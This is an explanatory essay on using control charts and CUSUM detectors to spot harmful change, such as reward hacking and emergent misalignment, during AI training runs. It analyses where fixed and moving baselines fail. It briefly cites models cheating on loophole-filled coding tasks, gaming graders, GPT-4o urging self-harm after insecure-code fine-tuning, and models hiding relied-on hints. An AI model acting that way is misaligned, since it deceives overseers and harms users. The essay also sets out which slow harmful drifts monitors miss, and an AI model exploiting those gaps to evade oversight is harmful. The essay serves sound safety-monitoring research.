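# Detecting harmful change in AI training runs that are supposed to change

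## What is change detection, and why is a training run a hard case for it?

Change detection is the branch of statistics that uses measurements arriving one after another to decide whether the process behind them has changed. Its oldest tool is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart first drew up in 1924 for an AT&T production facility, according to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025). Factories still use these charts to notice an overheated oven or a bad batch of raw material early.

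AI developers have a similar need. Training can make a language model more capable and also teach it to cheat or deceive, and a developer would rather find out during training than afterwards. But unlike a factory process, which is meant to stay the same, a training run is meant to change the model, so an alarm that fires whenever a measurement leaves its starting range will fire even when training is working as intended.

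### Training runs

A language model computes its output using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A training run is one continuous series of updates to these weights, called steps. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples, works out which small changes to the weights would have improved the model's score on that batch, and makes those changes. In pre-training, usually the longest stage, the score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of existing text.

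Later stages start from an existing model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (such as a test program or a second language model) scores its attempts, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

During training, the software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which developers can load and test like a finished model. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team of the Institute of Foundation Models (2026) released 380 checkpoints from six language models, including 68 from the largest.

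Training runs depend partly on chance, for example in how the model's attempts are sampled. A number called the seed fixes that randomness, so runs that differ only in seed show how much chance alone changes a measurement. The effect can be large. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with built-in loopholes, in which cheating became dominant at different training steps across repeated runs of the same recipe.

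### Two harms and four kinds of signal

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mentions a test in which the model has to write a thank-you note and knows that the score depends on a count of phrases like "grateful". A note stuffed with such phrases gets a high score, however bad it is. The reward rises whether the model learns to hack or learns the task, so we can't tell the two apart from the reward curve alone.

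Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task or on reward hacking. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the case that gave the phenomenon its name. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humans, in reply to prompts unrelated to programming.

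To catch harmful changes, developers track safety signals, which are quantities that may reveal harmful behaviour. The most direct signals come from testing the behaviour of checkpoints. Khursheed and colleagues gave a small open model coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 3% of them before reinforcement learning in hackable environments and on 38% afterwards. Such tests can take a lot of compute. The benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built has 3,202 items and requires ten sampled answers to each free-form prompt, so running it at every training step is impractical.

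Graders, usually other language models, can instead read what the model writes during training anyway, either transcripts of its actions or the reasoning it produces before an answer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the example of OpenAI's o3, which voiced awareness of being evaluated more often during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, with the rate rising from 2% to over 20%. This kind of grading depends on the model writing down the relevant thought. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that reasoning models often don't mention hints they relied on.

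Internal activations, the intermediate values a model computes to produce its output, do not depend on what the model writes about itself. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) proposes a monitor that uses these activations while the model is generating its response.

The easiest signals to collect are statistics of the loss and the weights, which the training software can log at every step. They include the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and the gradient norm (roughly, how much the loss on the current batch would change if the weights changed slightly). *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation Reveal* (2026) tested whether such logs give advance warning of sudden jumps in the loss in small models trained on modular addition. The recent minimum of the loss gave warning in all 23 cases, and the largest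 recent weight update in only 15. However, a jump in the loss is a fault in the training, and a model can learn to cheat without such a jump.

### The control chart

The textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* explains the control chart with a school project. For about five weeks, eleven-year-old Patrick Nolan recorded how many minutes past eight his school bus arrived. The average was 18.9 minutes, and the chart draws limits three standard deviations (a measure of spread) above and below it, at 27.4 and 10.4 minutes. On two mornings the bus arrived later than the upper limit. On one, its door opener had broken, and on the other, there was a new driver. The limits are meant to separate such disruptions, which Shewhart called assignable causes, from everyday variation due to traffic and weather, which he called common causes.

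Practitioners work in two stages. In Phase I, they compute limits from past data and investigate every point outside them. If they find a cause they can prevent in future, they drop the point and recompute the limits. In the chapter's example, a factory making electrical coils drops one group of measurements because a new supplier's material was poor and another because somebody had used the wrong die. The remaining data form the baseline, which defines normal behaviour. The chapter recommends at least 25 groups of four or five items from a stable process, which agrees with the guideline of 100 to 125 observations that Chang and Ghafariasl report.

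In Phase II, the chart triggers an alarm when a new measurement crosses the limits. The chart only raises the alarm, so people have to find the cause and fix it. *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (Wu, 2025) stresses that everything in Phase II depends on Phase I having been sound.

A false alarm is an alarm on a healthy process. Random variation will eventually push some value over almost any limit, so the useful measure is how often false alarms happen. The mean time to false alarm is the average time a detector runs on a healthy process before it alarms. The detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. Wider limits make false alarms rarer but also lengthen the detection delay.

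For training runs, lead time also matters. This is the time from the alarm to the point when harm can be measured directly. Suppose a model starts to change for the worse at step 1,000, the alarm comes at step 1,300, and a behaviour test first shows harm at step 1,800. The detection delay is 300 steps and the lead time is 500. If the test had shown harm at step 1,200, the lead time would be minus 100, and the developer would not have needed the detector.

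### Adding up small deviations

To compare signals with different units, statisticians convert each reading $x$ to a standardised value, using the mean and spread of the baseline:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{spread}}$$

Shewhart's chart alarms when $z$ lies beyond 3 in either direction. It judges every reading alone, so a small but lasting shift can go unnoticed for a long time. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a remedy, the cumulative-sum detector or CUSUM:

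$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

The detector alarms when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. As Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a plain running total wanders further and further from zero even when nothing has changed. Subtracting the slack $k$ at each reading pulls the total back down, so only a shift larger than $k$ can keep it rising for long. The floor at zero stops a run of low readings from making the total negative, which would delay the alarm after a later rise. The usual choice for $k$ is half the shift one wants to catch.

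Suppose a model cheats on a set of coding tasks at a baseline rate of 4%, with a spread of 1 percentage point between readings, and the developer sets $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

| Checkpoint | Cheating rate | $z$ | Calculation | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2% | −0.8 | 0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.3, so 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.6% | 1.6 | 0 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 1.1 |
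| 4 | 5.9% | 1.9 | 1.1 + 1.9 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.2 | 2.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 6.4% | 2.4 | 2.2 + 2.4 − 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 6.1% | 2.1 | 4.1 + 2.1 − 0.5 | 5.7, alarm |

No reading comes near $z = 3$, so Shewhart's chart would never have raised an alarm. The CUSUM also shows roughly when the change began. Its total was last at zero at checkpoint 2, so the rise started at checkpoint 3.

How good is a detector with these settings? Bourazas gives an approximation, due to the statistician David Siegmund, for the mean number of observations before an alarm:

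$$\frac{e^{b} - b - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = 2k(h + 1.166)$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, $b$ is 6.166 and the formula gives about 940 observations to a false alarm. For a process that has shifted upward by one standard deviation, $k$ is reduced by 1 in the formula, to −0.5, which gives about 10 observations to detection. These figures are for a one-sided detector, which looks only for increases. Running a second CUSUM for decreases halves the time to a false alarm, and the chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* computes 465 observations for the pair. According to the same chapter, Shewhart's chart gives a false alarm every 370 observations and takes 44 to detect the one-standard-deviation shift. It is slightly faster than CUSUM only for large shifts, taking 2.0 observations rather than 2.6 to detect a shift of three standard deviations.

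Taking ten observations to detect a change is quick on a production line, but for a model with 68 released checkpoints, it uses about a seventh of them. The figure of 940 observations between false alarms is for a single signal, and developers watch many. Twenty independent signals, each with its own CUSUM, would together produce a false alarm about every 47 observations.

Both figures also assume that readings are independent. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to go 200 observations between false alarms goes only 38 when each reading retains half of the previous one's deviation. Some dependence of this kind seems likely in a training run, because each checkpoint develops from the one before it.

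### No stable period

Known methods can handle correlation. A more serious problem is that Phase I needs a stretch of data from a process that is not changing, and a training run has no such stretch.

Much of the change during a training run is planned. The K2 Team pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) in two phases, with a different mix of data in the second. During mid-training, the team increased the length of text the model can handle at once from 8,000 tokens to 32,000, then 128,000, then 512,000, while lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth of its peak. It then used reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each of five domains, merged the five models into one, and finished with a round of fine-tuning. Each stage started from the previous stage's checkpoint, and almost any signal could be expected to move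 at each of these changes.

Signals can also move when nobody changes the settings. Suppose the gradient norm drifts upward for the first half of pre-training, then declines without returning to its starting level. No part of that curve would be a reliable baseline for the rest.

A CUSUM with a fixed baseline handles this sort of drift badly. If a signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation with every reading because the model is learning what it should, then, ignoring noise, it reaches the slack after five readings. At the fifteenth, the total reaches 5.5 and the alarm goes off. The detector has worked correctly, since the mean has shifted. Using the start of the run as the baseline, in place of a stable period, does not solve this problem and introduces other errors.

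### Changed, unexpected, harmful

Calling such an alarm an "anomaly" conflates three questions: whether the signal has changed, whether the change is outside what learning produces, and whether it is harmful. On a production line, knowing that the signal has changed is nearly enough to answer all three, because any lasting change is unexpected and most unexpected changes are bad. In training, a change can be a normal result of learning, and even an unusual change can be harmless.

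The control chart shows only whether the signal has changed. The same is true of the KL divergence, one of the most common measurements in reinforcement learning, which expresses as one number how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Wang and colleagues point out that it treats all deviations alike, whatever their direction. A model can adopt a flattering tone that its grader rewards while barely changing the KL divergence, and severe exploitation of graders occurs even when developers keep the KL divergence under a strict limit. The size of a change therefore doesn't show whether it is harmful, since a large change may be what the developer wanted.

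To tell whether a change lies outside what learning produces, we have to compare the run with others. Domingues and colleagues used matched controls. For twelve of their thirteen harmful fine-tuning datasets, they trained a second model on the same prompts, but with good answers in place of bad ones. Misalignment in the controls stayed near zero, so the bad answers caused the shift, rather than fine-tuning itself. But they trained each model only once, with a single seed, so they did not measure how much healthy runs vary. To monitor a live run, a detector would in effect need a reference trajectory, which is the signal's expected path over training and the normal variation around it, estimated from earlier healthy runs.

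Someone has to define harm by choosing a measure and a tolerance, because no amount of data about normal runs can supply that definition. A harmful shift is then a change that worsens the measure by more than the tolerance. Domingues and colleagues score eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. They also track coherence and capability, since a model that training has merely damaged also gives bad answers. The o3 figure shows a change but doesn't settle whether it is harmful. Voiced awareness of evaluation rose about tenfold, but one run cannot show whether healthy training of a similar model would do the same. The awareness is harmless in itself, although it may make the results of behaviour tests harder to trust.

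An expected change can also be harmful. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice will give more bad medical advice. Domingues and colleagues do not count this as emergent misalignment, because it is what the training taught, but the advice is no less harmful to a patient. The coding tasks of Deng and colleagues, which are full of loopholes, pose the same problem for a detector. Training on these tasks rewards hacking, so many runs can drift towards it, and a reference trajectory estimated from those runs would include hacking in its normal range. Whether a run was healthy must therefore be judged by a criterion independent of the detector under test.

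## What goes wrong when the baseline comes from the start of the run?

A training run has no stable period to use as a baseline, so the obvious substitute is the start of the run. The developer takes a few dozen or a few hundred readings of a signal, computes their mean and spread, and keeps both fixed for the rest of the run. This can fail in five ways, which need different repairs, and some repairs for one failure make another worse.

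### The signal moves although nothing is wrong

A CUSUM with a fixed baseline alarms on healthy drift, and slower drift only delays the alarm. If learning raises a signal by $d$ standard deviations per step, then, noise aside, the signal passes the slack $k$ after $k/d$ steps. From there the excess grows by $d$ with each step, so after $s$ more steps the total is about $ds^2/2$. Setting this equal to the threshold $h$ gives the time of the alarm:

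$$\frac{k}{d} + \sqrt{\frac{2h}{d}}$$

With $d = 0.02$, the signal takes 50 steps to move by one standard deviation, which is hard to see by eye. A CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ still alarms after about 47 steps, even though no harm is present. To avoid a false alarm through 1,000 steps of this drift, it would need a threshold of about 9,500. With that threshold, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in an otherwise steady signal would take about 19,000 steps to trigger an alarm.

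If learning lowers the signal instead, a detector that looks for increases misses harm. After 200 steps at the same rate, the signal is four standard deviations below its baseline. A harmful change that then raises it by four standard deviations only returns it to the baseline, so the detector does not react.

One example of such drift in reinforcement learning is the fall in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) reports that when models were trained on mathematics, entropy fell sharply early in training and then settled. A baseline taken from that early phase would set the normal level far too high.

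A developer can't simply subtract a standard curve, because how entropy changes depends on the training recipe. In *DeReason* (2026), a model that had already been fine-tuned began with an entropy of about 0.30, which declined slowly, while a model straight from pre-training began higher and ended lower. In *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026), entropy under one version of the method rose at first because the training objective included a bonus for it, then fell as the researchers reduced the bonus.

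Answer length is no steadier. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), answers grew longer for 1,000 steps of an ordinary reinforcement learning run and then got slightly shorter. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers an explanation. While a model fails nearly every problem, longer answers tend to lower the loss, so its answers grow. Once it occasionally solves a problem, its answers to that problem typically get shorter. The early growth therefore reflects a failure rate that training is supposed to reduce.

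A flat start doesn't show much about the rest of a run either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answer length under a standard method held steady briefly, then decayed towards zero as the model learned to skip its reasoning. Under the paper's own method, length stayed within a narrow band throughout with a length penalty and exploded without one. An early baseline would have worked here, because it would have flagged the two bad runs and not the good one. The same detector would have raised a false alarm on the 1,000-step rise in *Reasoning with Exploration*.

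Changes in transcript length can also distort safety signals. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of 1,000-token passages. If transcripts grow from 1,000 tokens to 3,000, the share of transcripts with a flag rises from 1% to about 3%, even though the reasoning is no worse.

These papers track entropy and length to make models reason better or with less compute, so they don't show how far a cheating rate or an activation score drifts. Of the signals they cover, entropy seems least suited to an early baseline because it can change fastest at the start of the run.

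### The noise changes

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 harmful requests at every checkpoint and records the share it refuses. If the true share is $p$ and there are $n$ requests, chance alone gives the recorded share a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Early in safety training, the model refuses half of the requests, and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. Later it refuses 97%, and the standard deviation is 1.7 points. A limit set three standard deviations from the mean using the early data is 15 points away, which is almost nine standard deviations at the later stage.

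Even if the developer raises the chart's mean to 97%, a Shewhart chart with the old spread will not alarm until refusals drop below 82%, whereas the correct limit is about 92%. The chart would usually miss a model that had begun to comply with 15 harmful requests in 100. A CUSUM would be more likely to catch a drop that large, but its slack is now 2.5 points, so it would tend to miss a lasting fall of one or two points.

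A signal can also get noisier during a run. In *DeReason*, the model trained straight from pre-training at first wrote answers of about 1,200 tokens, whatever their score. Later, high-scoring answers stayed as long or grew, while low-scoring ones shrank below 500 tokens. The average length in a batch then depended on how many answers scored well, so it probably varied more from batch to batch. If the spread doubles, limits set at three standard deviations at the start are only one and a half of the new standard deviations from the mean, and a healthy signal crosses them about once every seven or eight readings instead of once every 370.

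Shewhart charts are especially sensitive to this kind of error. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters*, simulated charts designed to run 200 readings between false alarms, using baselines from a stable process. With 50 single readings per baseline, the mean time to a false alarm had a standard deviation of 1,362 readings across Shewhart charts. Errors in estimating the spread caused nearly all of this variation. CUSUM charts varied less, but their performance suffered from errors in the mean as well as the spread.

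For single readings, Zwetsloot and Woodall estimate the spread from the differences between neighbouring readings. This suits a training run in that slow drift barely affects those differences, but correlation between readings does affect them. If each reading retains half of the previous one's deviation, the method underestimates the spread by about 30%, and a healthy signal crosses the three-standard-deviation limits roughly every 30 readings.

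### There is nothing to measure yet

Early in a run, a model may be unable to do what the developer is worried about. For example, a model that can't find the file containing its tests can't cheat by editing it, so the baseline rate of cheating and its estimated spread are both zero. Calculating the standardised value $z$ then means dividing by zero, and the first case of cheating looks infinitely abnormal.

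A behavior that never appears in the baseline samples may still have a nonzero rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 samples is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 0.3\%$. A baseline of 1,000 samples with no cases therefore only rules out rates above about 0.3%, and two cases in the next 1,000 would be weak evidence of any change. Ruling out rates above 0.01% takes about 30,000 samples with no cases.

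Interpreting a real rise is the harder problem. Suppose that throughout the run, the model would cheat on 10% of the tasks where it is able to. If it is able to cheat on 0.1% of tasks early in the run and 50% later, the observed rate rises from 0.01% to 5%. A test of 1,000 tasks would probably find no cheating early on and about 50 cases later. Training only made the model more capable of cheating, but the rise could easily be mistaken for evidence that training made it dishonest.

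The cheating may still be a harmful shift, because 5% can exceed the declared tolerance whatever the reason. But the reason affects what the developer should do, since returning to an earlier checkpoint would restore a model that is just as inclined to cheat but less skilled at it. A second test, in which the developer openly tells the model to cheat, would help separate inclination from skill, provided the model tries to cheat.

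### There are too few readings

Even on a stable process, a short baseline gives an inexact mean. The average of $n$ independent readings has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, or 0.2 for 25 readings. If the baseline mean is 0.2 too low, every later reading looks 0.2 too high, as though the process had shifted. For a one-sided CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, Siegmund's approximation, in the general form that Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, write out, gives these averages:

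| Baseline mean | Readings to a false alarm | Readings to detect a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 too low | 200 | 8 |
| Exact | 940 | 10 |
| 0.2 too high | 5,700 | 15 |

About one baseline in six is at least 0.2 too low, and another one in six is at least 0.2 too high. The developer can't tell which kind this run has. With a pair of CUSUMs set up to detect both increases and decreases, an error in either direction raises false alarms sooner. According to figures from JMP, a statistics software package, the pair's time to a false alarm falls from 465 readings to 139 when the mean is off by a quarter of a standard deviation.

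In *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties*, Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006) noted that many studies of control chart performance assumed a known mean and spread, although researchers already knew that estimating them mattered. Jones, Champ and Rigdon gave one of the earlier warnings in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*. They studied a chart that plots a weighted average of recent readings, and found that estimating the mean and spread could cause substantially more false alarms and yet make the chart less sensitive to real changes.

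Recommended baselines have grown accordingly. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reports that the statistician Charles Quesenberry called for around 300 single readings in 1993, and that later work on charts that monitor the spread often called for several thousand. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) finds that a CUSUM's time to false alarm still varied substantially with 1,000 baseline readings. A small baseline can do less harm when production runs are short. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) reports a chart that aimed for an average of 30 and achieved 24 to 31 with 25 baseline groups, but it recommends at least 100 groups where the target is strict.

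Behaviour tests on checkpoints can't supply this many readings. The K2 Team released 68 checkpoints of its largest model, less than a quarter of Quesenberry's figure of 300. Signals logged at every step reach 300 readings quickly, but if each reading retains half of the previous one's deviation from the mean, those 300 are equivalent to only about 100 independent readings. Keeping one reading in ten would weaken the correlation between readings, but Chang and Ghafariasl point out that the detector would then react ten times more slowly.

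### The start is already bad

*EWMA control charts in statistical process monitoring* (Zwetsloot, 2016) defines an in-control process as stable and subject only to causes inherent in it, so a process can be in control and still be bad. The model that Khursheed and colleagues trained in hackable environments was cheating on 38% of the test tasks by the end of training. If another stage of training started from that model with a new baseline, the detector would treat 38% as normal and alarm only if that rate rose.

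The problem is subtler when only some of the early readings are bad, because those readings can widen the limits enough to go undetected. Statisticians call this masking. Suppose a run has 25 early readings of a cheating rate. Twenty are near 4%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and five are near 12% because the model briefly found a loophole. The 20 good readings alone would put the upper limit at 7%. All 25 together have a mean of 5.6% and a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, which raises the limit to about 16%. The five bad readings fall below that limit, so the usual Phase I check removes nothing.

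Robust estimators give less weight to extreme readings. The median of the 25 readings would be about 4.3%, close to the true level. But Schoonhoven and Does note that most robust estimators of the spread handle either scattered outliers or a disturbance that affects a whole group of readings, and they propose an algorithm that handles both. In a training run, lasting contamination is probably more likely than scattered outliers, because a model that has found a rewarded loophole tends to keep using it. If most of the baseline readings are bad, the median reflects the bad behaviour.

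Factories get around a bad baseline by checking separately whether a process is stable and whether its output meets the specification. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) warns against conflating the two. For a training run, the specification would be a fixed ceiling that doesn't depend on the baseline, such as a cheating rate of 5%. This works for behaviour that the developer can test directly. But nobody knows in advance which values of entropy or an activation score are harmful, so the developer can't set a ceiling for them.

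### Dropping the warm-up, widening the limits, waiting longer

Many training runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. Leaving those steps out of the baseline removes some of the most unusual readings, but it also leaves the run unmonitored during the warm-up. Anything harmful the model learns in that period becomes part of the baseline that follows.

It's also unclear how many early steps to drop. In one run in *Reasoning with Exploration*, answer length rose for the first 1,000 steps. A developer who discarded those steps and then collected 300 readings would have a working detector at step 1,300, but its baseline would come from the point where the trend reversed. In another run in the same paper, which added an entropy bonus, entropy spiked after step 1,500, so the detector would have been ready only shortly before the spike.

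Widening the limits is a good remedy for having too few readings. Gandy and Kvaløy resample the baseline data many times to imitate the other baselines the developer might have drawn. They then raise the threshold until, say, 90% of baselines would give at least the intended time to false alarm. They call the resulting delay in detection modest, and with a reasonably large baseline it is. By Siegmund's formula, guaranteeing 940 readings to a false alarm in this way with a baseline of 100 means raising $h$ from 5 to about 6.3, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes 13 readings instead of 10. With a baseline of 25, $h$ has to be about 8.6 and detection takes 18 readings. Very early false alarms can remain a problem. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) finds that they become more likely as the baseline shrinks, even after widening, and recommends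 at least 100 baseline samples.

However, widening the limits helps very little against drift. For the signal that rises by 0.02 standard deviations per step, raising $h$ from 5 to 8.6 delays the false alarm only from step 47 to step 54. When the early spread was too large, wider limits hide even more harm.

Waiting longer reduces the error from noise, but the signal drifts while the developer waits. With one reading per step, the mean of $n$ readings lags about $dn/2$ behind the signal's current level. The drift also inflates the estimated spread if the developer computes it as an ordinary standard deviation. For $d = 0.02$, in units of the true standard deviation:

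| Baseline readings | Typical error from noise | Lag from drift | Estimated spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Quesenberry's 300 readings would give a baseline whose mean is three standard deviations out of date by the time it is finished, and whose spread is twice the true spread. The combined error in the mean from sampling and drift is smallest at about 17 readings, where it is roughly 0.3 standard deviations. An error of 0.2 was enough to cut the time to a false alarm from 940 readings to 200. So even when a signal drifts this slowly, no frozen baseline is both long enough to be precise and short enough to be current, which is why developers might prefer one that moves with the run.

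## Can the baseline move along with the run?

A baseline that moves with the run prevents many false alarms from healthy drift, because the detector compares each reading with the recent past instead of the start of training. The detector catches sudden faults well, but it only measures how fast a signal is changing, so it can miss a harmful change that happens no faster than normal learning, however large that change eventually becomes.

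### How to update a baseline

The simplest method is a rolling window. The detector computes the mean and spread of the last, say, 100 readings, and drops the oldest each time a new one arrives.

An exponentially weighted average does much the same without storing a window. After each reading $x_t$, the baseline $b$ moves a fixed fraction $w$ of the way towards it:

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + w\,(x_t - b_{t-1})$$

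With $w = 0.05$, the latest reading makes up 5% of the baseline, the one before it 4.75%, and so on back.

In 1987 the statistician Douglas Hawkins published the self-starting CUSUM, which needs no separate baseline period and can begin with the third reading. It handles each new reading in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of all earlier readings and divide by their spread.
2. Correct the result for how rough those two estimates still are.
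3. Add the corrected value to the CUSUM in the usual way.
4. If there is no alarm, include the reading in the mean and spread.

The correction uses Student's t-distribution, which describes how such a ratio varies when the spread is an estimate. With four earlier readings, a reading three spreads above their mean isn't very surprising, so it counts as 1.8. With 100, it counts as 2.9. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) describes a CUSUM that uses the ranks of the readings and doesn't require their spread. On normally distributed data, it performs about as well as an ordinary CUSUM that is given the spread.

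Self-starting charts solve the problem of too few readings, but they still raise false alarms when the signal drifts. Their baseline is the average of all past readings, so on a steady slope it stays halfway between the starting value and the current one. For the signal that rises by 0.02 standard deviations per step, a self-starting chart only delays the false alarm from step 47 to about step 82.

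### Detecting loss spikes

Moving baselines work well for sudden jumps in the loss, known as loss spikes. The loss falls during pre-training, so a fixed baseline soon goes out of date. In *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team describes training a 70-billion-parameter model for 1.25 million steps. It scores each loss value $y_t$ against a rolling median $m_t$, taken over the latest 1% of the run:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}$$

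Here MAD is the median distance of recent loss values from the rolling median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The team counts any score above 5 as a spike.

Using a rolling median as the baseline keeps a spike from distorting the baseline it is compared against. *K2-Horizon* describes a stretch of training in which the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. In a window of 2,100 steps, that spike would raise a rolling mean by at least 0.08, several times the usual fluctuation, but would barely move the median.

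*K2-Horizon* applies the same score to every pre-training run of its six models. The largest model had 376 spike episodes, counting stretches of training that the team later discarded. In the first phase, half of the episodes lasted four steps or fewer. According to *K2-V2*, narrow spikes often correct themselves, but wide ones sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tests.

The K2 Team computed these scores after the fact. It also scored the discarded stretches against the median and spread of the run it eventually kept, which aren't available during training. The live monitor for the largest model used fixed limits. It rolled the run back when ten consecutive losses all exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. It sent a notification when five consecutive losses all exceeded 0.95 and at least one exceeded 0.99.

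Fixed limits need resetting whenever the normal loss changes. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase, but 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second, which used different data. This would have triggered the notification limits almost immediately. A moving baseline would also have raised an alarm at the change of phase, but it would then have adapted without being reset.

### Predicting loss spikes

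*K2-Horizon* also tests whether the gradient norm predicts spikes in its largest model, and finds that it gives little warning. The norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. When its logarithm was one standard deviation higher over those steps, the odds of a spike were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. Readings from 11 to 100 steps before the spike did not measurably improve the prediction. The team notes that the late rise may already be part of the spike.

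*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* reports much earlier warnings in small transformers that learned addition modulo 97. For each of four training recipes, the researchers chose warning rules using four runs and tested them on four more. Each run lasted 8,000 updates. A spike generally meant at least a tenfold rise in the loss, and a warning counted if it came in the 500 updates before the spike.

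The recent minimum of the loss and five of the other 20 statistics in the comparison warned of all 23 spikes. One of those five measured how closely each weight-norm reading's deviation from the trend resembled the next reading's. The minimum of the weight norm warned of only 14 spikes. The minimum of the gradient norm warned of 22, which appears to conflict with *K2-Horizon*.

However, the two studies addressed different questions. A window of 500 updates is 6% of a small run, while 100 steps is less than 0.05% of the first phase of the large one. The small models' spikes were also much bigger. *K2-Horizon* counts a rise in the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 in a single step as a spike, because the rise is about 15 times the usual fluctuation.

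The spikes in small and large models may also have different causes. The small models trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums, while a large model in pre-training trains mostly on new text. The small models' spikes are a known type that occurs when the weights of the final layer stop growing rapidly. The researchers could also tune their rules on earlier runs of the same recipes, while the K2 Team trained its largest model once.

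The perfect score also came with false alarms. The rule based on the minimum loss raised 2.3 per 10,000 updates scored, or up to 30 across the 16 test runs. A developer who acted on every warning would have been responding to a false alarm about half the time.

Another experiment in the study compares moving and fixed baselines. The researchers trained small image classifiers and, at a known step, froze layers, removed weights or cut the learning rate. One rule compared recent values of a statistic with those just before them, and the other ran a CUSUM against a baseline from the start of the run. When the statistic was the average change in the weight norm per update, both rules detected 27 of 28 interventions. On 16 comparison records, the moving rule gave no false alarms, while the CUSUM gave false alarms on 12. The median delay was 500 updates for the moving rule and 2,500 for the CUSUM.

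The moving rule didn't do better on every statistic. For one measure of spread, it gave false alarms on ten records, while the CUSUM gave them on four. The interventions were also all abrupt, which suits a moving baseline.

### What a moving baseline misses

Suppose a signal rises by $d$ standard deviations per step, and an exponentially weighted baseline follows it. At each step, the baseline closes a fraction $w$ of the gap, and the signal then moves ahead by another $d$. The gap $g$ therefore changes according to

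$$g_{t+1} = (1-w)\,g_t + d$$

The gap $g$ stops changing when $wg = d$, so it settles at $d/w$. A rolling mean of $n$ readings has the same problem, with a gap of $d(n+1)/2$.

With $w = 0.05$ and $k = 0.5$, any slope up to 0.025 standard deviations per step keeps the gap within the slack. Ignoring noise, the CUSUM's total then never grows, so the signal can move 25 standard deviations in 1,000 steps without an alarm.

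With a moving baseline, the CUSUM can also miss sudden, lasting jumps. After a jump of one standard deviation, the CUSUM with a frozen baseline grows by 0.5 at every reading until it alarms. With the moving baseline, the gap shrinks by 5% per reading and falls below the slack after 14 readings. By then the total has reached only 3.2, below the alarm threshold of 5, and it declines from there. The table shows the limits for three baseline weights, again ignoring noise.

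| Baseline weight $w$ | Steepest slope missed, per step | Movement missed over 1,000 steps | Largest lasting jump missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 25 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.7 |

*All movements are in standard deviations.*

A slower baseline misses less harm but gives false alarms on milder learning. To avoid false alarms on healthy drift of slope $d$, the weight must be at least $d/k$. The detector will then also miss any harmful drift with the same slope and direction.

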